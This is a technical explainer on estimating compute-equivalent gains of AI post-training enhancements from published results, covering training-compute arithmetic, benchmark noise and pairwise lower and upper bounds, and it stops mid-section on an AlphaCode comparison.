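# Estimating compute-equivalent gain from published results: bounds, point estimates and their reliability

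## What a compute-equivalent gain is, and why it is read from published results

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) expresses how much a technique improves an AI model as a multiple of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A gain of 5 means that developers without the technique would need five times as much training compute to reach the same performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure in a survey of post-training enhancements, which are techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as a better prompt or access to a web browser. Every gain in the survey comes from results that other researchers had already reported.

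Compute-equivalent gain addresses the lack of a common unit for comparing techniques. Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and usually report a technique's benefit as points gained. If one technique adds ten points on a mathematics test and another adds ten points on a test of general knowledge, we can't tell from the scores which did more, because ten points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard to gain on the other. Some benchmarks don't use points at all. Language-modelling tests often report perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Even on a single test, the same gain in points can represent different amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, give the example of a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy, which is far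 more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. The first removes all but about one in five hundred of the errors, while the second removes fewer than half.

One solution is to build a common scale from the benchmark scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a single capability number to each of 179 models, using the models' results on 38 benchmarks. The ranking broadly matches users' experience of the models. GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65, but the unit means little outside the fit, and Ho and colleagues concede that such a number isn't very informative by itself. Training compute, by contrast, can be measured without any benchmark, and developers already budget in it.

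### Training compute and scaling curves

A language model learns by predicting text, which it processes in short pieces called tokens. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), grows with the amount of text and with the size of the model, because a bigger model needs more operations per token. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

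A model family is a set of models built and trained alike that differ mainly in size and training compute. For example, Google's PaLM family has three models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same 780 billion tokens. Within a family, performance tends to rise with compute in a regular way, and plotting this rise gives the family's scaling curve. The regularity is clearest for loss, the model's average error in predicting text. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey of training methods, cites an early fit in which loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.050. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%.

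Loss is a poor common unit because it misses most of what a post-training enhancement does. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss describes the raw model and does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Loss also stays the same when someone writes a better prompt, or has the model answer fifty times and submits the most common answer. Benchmark scores respond to such changes. They also rise with compute, roughly along an S-shaped curve that is flat where the test is too hard for the model, steep in the middle, and flat again near the maximum.

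A model's performance depends on how developers use their training compute as well as how much they have. They can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and training is compute-optimal when the split between model size and data gives the best performance for the compute used. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size. With ten times the compute, developers would train a model five times larger on only about twice the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models, concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, had the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

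This matters for the CEG because the measure treats a model's training compute as the amount needed to reach its score. If the developers of a large baseline model allocated their compute badly, they could have reached the same score with less, and a gain calculated from the compute they actually used is too high.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes pre-training compute as an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability. Developers now get much of their progress from reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A count of pre-training operations is therefore less useful than it was for comparing two unrelated models. The CEG can still be used if the baseline models all come from one family, because the other ingredients then stay roughly fixed while compute varies. Davidson and colleagues accordingly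 define the gain relative to a model family, so the same technique can have one gain on PaLM and a different one on GPT-3.

### The definition in four steps

Call a model that uses the technique the enhanced model, and a model without it the baseline model. For one technique and one benchmark, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Train a baseline model compute-optimally with compute C, and record its score, p.
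2. Train an enhanced model with the same compute C, also optimally, and record its score, q.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a baseline model, again trained optimally, would reach the score q.
4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

In an invented example, a baseline model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 40% on a mathematics test, and the same model with the technique scores 54%. A larger baseline model, trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP, also scores 54%. The compute-equivalent gain is 5 × 10²² divided by 10²², which is 5.

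In symbols, if f is the baseline family's scaling curve, then C′ = f⁻¹(q) and the gain is f⁻¹(q)/C. The baseline model's starting score, p, does not appear in the formula. On a graph with compute along the bottom and score up the side, points gained are a vertical distance and the CEG is a horizontal one, and the slope of the curve determines how one converts to the other. In the invented example, 14 points correspond to a factor of 5 because the baseline improves by about 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a benchmark where tenfold compute brings only 7 points, the same 14 points would correspond to a factor of 100. So a large CEG can mean that the technique is very good, or that extra training does little to raise scores on that benchmark.

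A gain of 5 also doesn't mean the technique is as useful overall as five times the compute. More training tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a calculator helps with arithmetic. C′ can also correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which applies this definition to newer systems, notes that a very large gain may imply a run for which not enough text exists.

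If the baseline's curve flattens out below q, no amount of compute reaches q, so C′ doesn't exist and the ratio is undefined. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with programs that turn a language model into an agent by letting it run code, store memories or browse the web. A bare model of any size can't do many of the tasks such agents do, and for several of these techniques the survey gives no estimate of the gain.

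### Extra compute and saved compute

The four steps estimate how much extra compute the baseline would need to match the enhanced model. One can also estimate how much compute the technique saves. To do this, one takes a baseline model trained with compute C, finds the smaller amount of compute at which an enhanced model matches it, and divides C by that amount.

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown asked the saved-compute question about a whole field's progress instead of a single technique. They counted the operations that newer designs needed to match the accuracy of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, which was 79.1% on a standard test (an answer was right if the correct label was among the model's top five). By 2019, the number of operations had fallen by a factor of 44. Saved compute is easier to measure because the runs are smaller than the original, whereas measuring extra compute requires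 baseline runs larger than the original, possibly larger than anyone has attempted. Hernandez and Brown suggested extrapolating scaling curves when such runs would take too much compute.

Most later experimental work also defines the gain in terms of saved compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide the baseline model's compute by the compute of a more efficient model that performs equally well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. They use the term "CEG multiplier" only for the value of f(C) at one chosen C.

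The extra-compute and saved-compute definitions give the same number only if the gain is the same at every scale. For example, a technique might have an extra-compute gain of 5 at 10²² FLOP but only 2.5 at 4 × 10²¹. An enhanced model trained with 4 × 10²¹ FLOP then performs like a baseline model trained with 2.5 times as much, which is 10²², so the saved-compute gain at 10²² is 2.5 rather than 5. Both figures are correct. They differ because the saved-compute definition uses a smaller enhanced model, so it gives the lower figure when the technique works better at larger scale and the higher figure when it works worse there.

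Davidson and colleagues call the alternative definition equally valid and warn against careless comparison between the two. The warning applies to some of the techniques they study. Prompting a model to reason step by step, for instance, usually helps bigger models more. They report each gain only at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique and don't extrapolate to larger models.

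### Why the survey relied on other papers' results

The survey set out to find what post-training enhancements are worth and what they cost, partly because of what the answer means for regulation. If cheap techniques can match expensive training, many more groups can push a model's abilities forward, and rules aimed at large training runs will miss them. Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen examples in five categories:

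- tools, such as a calculator or a search engine;
- prompting, such as including solved examples in the question;
- scaffolding, meaning programs that structure a model's reasoning and pass work between copies of it;
- solution choice, where the model produces many answers and some procedure picks one;
- data, meaning better material for fine-tuning, a short round of additional training.

They concluded that most of the techniques improve benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. Running the enhanced model sometimes took no more compute than before and sometimes about a hundred times as much.

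Following the four steps properly for fourteen techniques would have been a very large project. Each technique needs a family of baseline models at several scales, all trained compute-optimally, with enhanced counterparts. The survey cites an estimate of around $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4 alone. Small experiments cost far less; the final runs of Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight graphics processors, with models of at most 29 million parameters. But they studied changes to a model's design and training, whereas many post-training enhancements only start to work once a model is large enough. A small experiment on step-by-step prompting could easily have found no gain. Prompting methods need only new tests of existing models, with no new training, but Davidson and colleagues write that they lacked the capacity even for their own evaluations.

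Published papers often cover the first two steps of the definition, because a team that proposes a technique often tests it on several models from one family and reports the scores with and without it. Step 3 is harder because published families have few members, spaced far apart, and rarely include a baseline model that scores exactly q. In the PaLM family, for example, the two largest models differ in training compute by a factor of about 9. If the 62-billion-parameter model with the technique beats the 540-billion-parameter model without it, the gain is more than about 9, but the scores don't show how much more, so this result is only a lower bound. The alternative is to draw a curve through the few available baseline scores and read C′ off it. This gives a point estimate, a single best-guess value, but its accuracy depends on the curve.

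Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the method can provide only bounds, or point estimates that rest on "scaling laws fit from very few datapoints". Many of the comparisons also involve models whose developers had not trained them compute-optimally, and this remains a problem with later models. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) describes a trend, most visible in Meta's Llama 3 models, of training on ten times more tokens than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. Davidson and colleagues say they don't have high confidence in any individual estimate, though they think the estimates together are informative about the typical size of the benefit. They would prefer controlled experiments with enhanced and baseline models from the same family, compute-optimal training throughout, and benchmarks chosen in advance.

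## Working out training compute and scores from other people's papers

Calculating a gain from published results requires the training compute and benchmark score of at least two models, one enhanced and one baseline. The paper that introduces a technique nearly always reports the scores but often omits the compute, especially for models trained by others. The reader then has to work out the compute from other details, such as the size of the model and the length of its training.

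### The 6 × parameters × tokens rule

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. This rule is approximate because it leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with the earlier ones in the text. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues use 3.1 × 10²³.

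Papers that don't state the number of training tokens may still give the number of training steps and the amount of text in each step. Meta's OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, trained for 140,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which makes 280 billion tokens and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. For GPT-Neo, a family of open models, Davidson and colleagues estimated about 260 billion tokens from the size of the training dataset and 210 billion from the number and size of the steps. They treat this as a close match, although the estimates differ by about a fifth.

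Toolformer is a version of GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. GPT-J took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and by the rule, the fine-tuning added only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the total. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train (3.1 × 10²³ divided by 1.5 × 10²²). On question answering, it also beat OPT-66B, which took about 7 times as much. The ratios of parameter counts, 29 and 11, overstate the differences in compute because GPT-J was trained on more text than either of the larger models, roughly 400 billion tokens.

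If a paper describes the hardware, one can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's maximum speed, and the fraction of that speed achieved in training. Davidson and colleagues used both methods on Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model went through 6 million fine-tuning examples four times. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per example, the rule gives 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Fine-tuning ran on 20 chips for 200 hours, which gives 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming the chips achieved half their maximum speed. The agreement is reassuring because the two calculations rest on different assumptions. Orca's original training, before fine-tuning, took far more compute, about 8 × 10²² FLOP.

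### When parameter counts are enough

A gain depends only on the ratio between two amounts of compute. If two models were trained on the same number of tokens, the token count and the 6 cancel, and the ratio of compute equals the ratio of parameters. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, so the 175-billion-parameter model took about 26 times as much compute as the 6.7-billion one. Every PaLM model was trained on 780 billion tokens, so the largest took about 9 times as much compute as the second largest and about 67 times as much as the smallest.

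Dividing parameter counts can give a slightly wrong ratio, because model names round the counts. For one mathematics result, Davidson and colleagues write the ratio as 175B/6B ≈ 26, but 175 divided by 6 is about 29. A ratio of 26 is correct for a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

Estimating training compute ratios from parameter counts alone fails badly for AlphaCode, DeepMind's family of program-writing models, because the larger versions were trained on more text. The smallest model has 284 million parameters and was trained on 354 billion tokens, while the "9B" version has 8.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1,250 billion tokens. The ratio between them is 31 using parameters alone and slightly over 100 with tokens included. Between the smallest model and the "1B" version, including tokens raises the ratio from about 4 to about 6.

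Training models of different sizes on the same number of tokens also conflicts with the Chinchilla rule for compute-optimal training, so the shortcut works best on model families that don't fit the definition of compute-equivalent gain well.

This conflict affects one of the survey's own calculations, a second estimate for step-by-step prompting that uses Anthropic models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues expected these models to be closer to compute-optimal than PaLM because they came later. But they assumed that both models were trained on the same number of tokens, which they inferred from an earlier Anthropic paper because the source paper doesn't state it. If the larger model was trained on proportionally more text, compute would grow with the square of model size, and a gain that they report as 2 would be 4.

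### Models with undisclosed compute

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4 or of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, so the gain from Orca's fine-tuning depends on how much more training compute ChatGPT used. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-3.5 used more than GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP) and less than a tenth of what GPT-4 used (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by outside estimates). These limits are about 4 and 24 times Orca's total of 8.2 × 10²² FLOP. They used the geometric mean of the two ratios, about 10, as their estimate.

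A geometric midpoint suits a ratio because it lies the same factor from both ends, here about 2.5. An ordinary average would have given 14. But the calculation gives no reason to think 10 is more likely than 5 or 20. The midpoint also depends on the guess about GPT-4, since that guess sets the upper limit.

Another of the survey's estimates depends on the ratio of GPT-4's training compute to GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on a programming test when it used LATS, an agent program that lets a model try out and revise many solutions. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about 10, citing common estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 2 × 10²⁴ for GPT-3.5.

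The two calculations are inconsistent. The LATS estimate uses 2 × 10²⁴ as the best guess for GPT-3.5's training compute, while the Orca estimate uses it as the upper limit, with a midpoint that implies about 8 × 10²³. Orca's gain should be 24 if the higher figure is right, and the ratio for LATS should be about 25 if the lower one is.

Sometimes a developer discloses the ratio between two models' training compute but neither amount. The larger of two OpenAI models had roughly 200 times the pre-training compute of the smaller, and that ratio was enough for Davidson and colleagues to estimate the gain from one method of checking mathematical solutions. To estimate how much compute the method itself used, they also needed the number of tokens in GPT-4's training. They got about 10 trillion by applying the Chinchilla rule to the outside estimate of GPT-4's compute, so any error in that estimate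 also affects the token count.

### How errors in compute affect the gain

When the gain comes from comparing two models, it is the baseline model's compute divided by the enhanced model's compute. Overestimating the baseline model's compute by a factor of 2 therefore doubles the estimated gain, while overestimating the enhanced model's compute by the same factor halves it. If both compute estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2, the gain can be wrong by a factor of 4 in either direction.

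Errors that affect both models equally cancel, so it doesn't matter if the true multiplier is 5.5 instead of 6, or if the token count for a whole family is 20% too high. This is one reason to compare models within a family. No errors cancel in the comparison of Orca with ChatGPT, and because Orca's compute is fairly well known, nearly all the uncertainty about ChatGPT's compute carries over into the gain.

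### Reading scores from charts and small tests

Davidson and colleagues took many of their scores from charts, including those for step-by-step prompting and for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can browse the web. A small misreading is harmless if one model clearly beats the other, but it matters more when the scores are close or when someone uses the score to read a gain off a fitted curve.

The estimated gain depends on the slope of the scaling curve, and so does the error from misreading a score. A one-point misreading changes the gain by about 12% if tenfold compute adds 20 points to the score, but by about 39% if it adds only 7. Reconstructing a whole scaling curve from a published figure risks such an error at every data point.

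Even an exact score depends partly on luck, because a benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. If a model gets a fraction p of such questions right, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). HumanEval, the programming test in the LATS comparison, has 164 problems. A model with a true success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 points on it, so it could easily score anywhere between 74% and 86%. If ten times the compute raises the score by 7 points, an error of 3 points changes the estimated compute-equivalent gain by a factor of about 2.7. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

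The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score. If two models both scored around 80% on HumanEval and their mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 points. In practice some of the noise cancels, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Working out how much cancels requires the results for each question, which a chart or table of percentages doesn't contain. The survey gives no test-set sizes or margins of error for the scores.

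Scores also depend on the test procedure. In one experiment, a model wrote its own programming puzzles, and its developers then fine-tuned it on the solutions that worked. The survey's estimate for this method is based on scores that treat a test problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds. Davidson and colleagues note that the gain is significantly bigger with 10 attempts, though the models and their training compute are the same.

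Scores from different papers may also not be comparable. For LATS on the question-answering test HotpotQA, Davidson and colleagues used one paper's figure for the improvement over an earlier agent (39 points) and another's for the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (15 points). If the two teams used different prompts or samples of questions, a one-point difference may not represent the same improvement in both papers.

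### What developers disclose in 2026

Outside estimates of the leading models' training compute remain unreliable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

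A reply in backslashN's thread shows how an estimate can be too high. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had estimated the training compute of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using assumptions about chips, prices and profit margins. These implied about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. After Kaplan's post, Nesov suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each. By the rule, the new assumptions give about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the earlier figure. The change is so large because the number of parameters counts twice, once directly and once through the number of tokens. If the newer estimate is right, using the older one for a baseline model would make the resulting gain four times too high.

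Kaplan's statement gives only an upper limit on compute, and only for "most" of the year's releases, so it doesn't establish how much compute any particular model used. Nesov points out that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their models' pretraining loss over time, but loss can't replace either input. The two companies measure it on different datasets, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* explains. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

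Most other disclosures concern whole companies. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Since September, Anthropic has also reported how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work, for example, took about 6% of research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Readers can't work out how many operations went into a given model from either the spending total or the percentages.

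Evaluators with inside access can't always publish what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose their compute use and have an independent auditor verify it. Their example divides a company's compute by purpose, with 64% for research on capabilities and 19% for serving customers. With a disclosure in that form, outsiders would still have to estimate each model's training compute.

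## Bounds from comparing pairs of models

Many of the survey's estimates are lower bounds, which Davidson and colleagues derive from cases where an enhanced model beats a larger baseline.

### The pairwise rule and its proof

An appendix to the survey sets out the procedure. For each benchmark in a paper, one looks for pairs of models in which:

- one model uses the technique and the other doesn't;
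- the model without the technique took more compute to train;
- the model with the technique scores higher anyway;
- both have the same architecture and training method, apart from their size, the amount of training data and the technique itself.

The gain is then greater than the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's.

In the proof, as before, C is the enhanced model's training compute, q is its score, f is the baseline's scaling curve, and C′ is the compute at which the baseline would reach q. Let B be the training compute of the larger baseline.

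1. By definition f(C′) = q, and the enhanced model won, so f(C′) > f(B).
2. Because f rises with compute, C′ > B, and therefore C′/C > B/C.

In the invented example from the first section, an enhanced model trained with 10²² FLOP had a gain of 5. If the only larger baseline had used 4 × 10²² FLOP, the enhanced model would have beaten it by two points, and readers could have concluded only that the gain is more than 4. A win by a tenth of a point or by thirty points would have given the same bound.

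The proof relies on several assumptions:

- **The baseline's score rises with compute.** If the curve is flat or dips between two sizes, beating the larger model is no harder than beating the smaller one, but it gives a higher bound.
- **The models come from one family.** Otherwise the smaller model may win because of better data or a better design.
- **The developers trained the larger baseline compute-optimally.** Otherwise the bound may be too high.
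- **The win is real.** The proof uses the models' true scores, while a paper reports scores on a limited number of questions.
- **The compute ratio is right.**

### Upper bounds and near ties

If the enhanced model scores lower than the larger baseline, then C′ < B and the gain is less than B/C. The survey's appendix doesn't include this case, but Davidson and colleagues use it to put the gain for Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, below 9 on two benchmarks. If an enhanced model scores lower than a baseline of its own size, the gain is below 1, meaning that the technique reduces performance.

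A badly trained baseline can make a lower bound false, but not an upper bound. If the developers of the larger baseline wasted half its compute, a lower bound calculated from that model may be twice as high as the evidence supports. An upper bound would be looser than necessary but still true, because an enhanced model that loses to a badly trained baseline would also lose to a well-trained one with the same compute.

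When the enhanced model scores only slightly lower, Davidson and colleagues allow B/C as a rough point estimate, because C′ must be close to B if the two scores are almost equal. They say the difference should be small relative to the overall variation in performance from scaling, but give no threshold.

The slope of the curve near the tie determines how much compute a score gap represents, so overall variation in scores can be a poor guide. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3's scores with one solved example in the prompt range from 64.3% for the smallest model to 80.5% for the largest. Between the two largest models, the score rises by only 2.7 points while compute grows 13-fold. A one-point gap there corresponds to a factor of about 2.6 in compute, even though it is small relative to the full range of scores.

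### Verification on school mathematics

The clearest use of the rule is in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with about 1,000 kept for testing. The baseline was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the other 7,500 problems and their solutions. The model gave one answer to each test problem.

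Verification adds a second model that rates answers. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model briefly and had it write 100 solutions to every training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On the test, the first model again wrote 100 solutions per problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. This takes about 200 times as much compute per problem as giving a single answer, by the survey's estimate.

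When trained on the full set of training problems, the 6-billion-parameter model with verification slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model used 26 times as much training compute, so the gain is more than 26. Cobbe and colleagues describe the benefit as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size.

The whole bound depends on verification's win, which was slight. On 1,000 problems, a score between 20% and 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.6 points. Cobbe and colleagues averaged three runs of each system, which reduces the noise from individual training runs but not from the choice of test problems. They also found a bug in the calculator that their models used. Fixing it raised verification's score by about a point, so the true margin may be a little larger than the published one.

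The bound also applies only to the full training set. With few training problems, verification did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and Cobbe and colleagues advise against using it in that case.

### Retrieval on four text datasets

RETRO, a system from DeepMind, looks up passages similar to the text it is processing and uses them to predict what comes next. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) trained some models with retrieval from the start and added it to others afterwards. To add it afterwards, they froze the trained model's parameters and trained only the new retrieval components, using about 3% as much text as the original training. The survey uses only the models that had retrieval added afterwards, because only their retrieval is a post-training enhancement.

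Davidson and colleagues read the results from a chart of four datasets:

| Dataset | Result | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 172M model with retrieval beats 1.5B baseline | more than 8 |
| C4 (web pages) | 425M model with retrieval beats 7.5B baseline | more than 17 |
| Wikitext103 (Wikipedia articles) | every model with retrieval beats every baseline | more than 43 |
| Curation Corpus (summaries of articles) | almost no improvement | none |
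| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | almost no improvement | none |

All the models trained on about 419 billion tokens, so the bounds are ratios of parameter counts. Those counts depend on whether they include the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, which make up nearly half of the smallest model and much less of the largest. For the original models, the bound of 43 becomes 30 with embeddings (7.5 billion parameters against 247 million) and 53 without them (7 billion against 132 million). The bound of 17 on C4 likewise becomes 13 with embeddings and 19 without.

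Retrieval helps a lot on Wikitext103 but not at all on Curation Corpus. The summaries in Curation Corpus contain only information from the article, which the model has already seen, so retrieved passages have little to add. For Wikitext103, Borgeaud and colleagues tried to remove test text from the retrieval database, but some of it remained, and a model that finds the passage it is supposed to predict can copy it.

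In a separate experiment on Wikitext103, a small model had a perplexity of 21.5 without retrieval, 18.5 when it could search Wikipedia, and 3.2 with the full database of 1.8 trillion tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues say the drop to 3.2 is partly due to overlap with the test set. They found that retrieval also helps on passages with little overlap, and they conclude that leaked text accounts for only a modest fraction of RETRO's gains overall. They summarize retrieval as matching a tenfold increase in parameters on certain datasets. The bound of 43 is probably the least useful of the three for estimating the gain on new text.

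### Few-shot prompting

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 models of eight sizes with no solved examples before the question (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and several (few-shot). From the results, Davidson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of about 2 on PIQA, about 2 on CoQA (a test of questions asked in conversation) and more than 26 on SuperGLUE (a collection of language-understanding tests). The SuperGLUE estimate comes from a comparison in which the 6.7-billion-parameter model with examples beat the 175-billion-parameter model without them.

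The published scores, in per cent, allow a closer look at PIQA and at LAMBADA, which the survey doesn't use for this technique:

| Model size | PIQA, zero-shot | PIQA, one-shot | PIQA, few-shot | LAMBADA, zero-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 75.1 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 63.6 | 57.0 |
| 2.7B | 75.6 | 74.3 | 75.4 | 67.1 | 78.1 |
| 6.7B | 78.0 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| 13B | 78.5 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 72.5 | 81.3 |
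| 175B | 81.0 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 86.4 |

The estimate for PIQA is weak. According to the survey, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with several examples outperforms the 13-billion-parameter model with one example, but both score 77.8%. A tie would still justify a rough estimate of 2 with the right baseline, but a one-shot prompt already contains a solved example, and the survey counts one-shot prompting as part of the enhancement on SuperGLUE. The 6.7-billion-parameter model does no better with several examples (77.8%) than with none (78.0%), so there is no sign of a gain at that size.

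On LAMBADA, the published scores support a much higher bound for few-shot prompting than any the survey reports. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scores 78.1% with examples, more than the 175-billion-parameter model scores without them, so the gain at 2.7 billion parameters is above 65. The 6.7-billion-parameter model beats the same baseline by a wider margin, so a single lucky score is unlikely to be the explanation. At 1.3 billion parameters, however, examples lower the score from 63.6% to 57.0%, so the gain there is below 1. Each bound applies only at the enhanced model's own scale.

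### The limit set by the tested models

A lower bound cannot exceed the training compute of the largest baseline divided by that of the smallest enhanced model. Verification's bound of 26 and retrieval's bound of 43 are both at this limit. In each case the smallest enhanced model beat the largest baseline, so the published results are equally consistent with a gain of 50 and a gain of 5,000.

A stronger enhanced model can give a weaker bound. Cobbe and colleagues also tried verification with the 175-billion-parameter model, but they had no larger baseline to compare it with, so the best bound they could get from it is 1.

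The bounds are also limited to a few values. PaLM has three sizes, so a technique tested on it can only have a lower bound of about 8, 9 or 67. This is why 9 and 67 recur in the survey's results for step-by-step prompting. Techniques with true gains of 10 and 60 would both be reported as "more than 9" if they were applied to the 62-billion-parameter model.

Widely spaced model sizes also leave a wide interval between the lower and upper bounds. If an enhanced model beats one baseline and loses to the next one up, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound equals the ratio of the two baselines' compute. On CoQA, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with examples beat the 13-billion one without them, and the next size that Brown and colleagues tested was 175 billion. Unless the win was a near tie, "about 2" is only a lower bound. If the model lost to the 175-billion one, its gain was between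 2 and 26. The geometric midpoint is about 7, which could be wrong by a factor of nearly 4 in either direction.

Adding one more baseline can greatly change the bound for the same technique. AlphaCode writes many candidate programs for each problem, and the survey estimates the gain from increasing their number from a thousand to a million. With a million candidates, the 300-million-parameter model beat the 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand, so Davidson and colleagues give a gain of more than 100. DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter model took nearly four times as much compute to train as the 9-billion one, but both scored 16.9% with a thousand candidates. The 300-million-parameter model therefore beat the 41-billion one too, which gives a bound of nearly 400 by the pairwise rule.

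The higher figure isn't credible, because DeepMind stopped training the 41-billion-parameter model early and it was undertrained for its size. But the rule doesn't exclude that figure, so readers have to notice for themselves that the baseline's curve is flat at the top.

### A difference of one problem

The survey's main estimate for AlphaCode covers six techniques that improve fine-tuning and the selection of programs to submit. When each model generated a thousand candidate programs per problem, the smallest model solved 7.5% of problems with the techniques, while the 1-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% without them. The larger model took about 6 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gain is greater than 6.

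In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured these scores on a validation set of only 117 problems, not on their separate test set of 165. Developers use a validation set to make design decisions. On 117 problems, 0.8 percentage points is slightly less than one problem.

Li and colleagues give a confidence interval of 6.5% to 6.8% for the 6.7% score, and the smaller model's score is well outside it. They calculated the interval by fine-tuning at least three copies of the model and repeatedly resampling the copies and their programs. They didn't resample the 117 problems, so the interval shows how much the score would vary if they repeated the experiment on the same problems, but not how the model would do on different ones.

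For that question, the standard error of each score is up to about 2.4 points, three times the difference between the models. Some of that noise cancels because both models attempted the same problems. But even if the enhanced model solved every problem that the baseline solved, it would have to solve six more, a difference of 5 points, to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance.

Two further details weaken the comparison:

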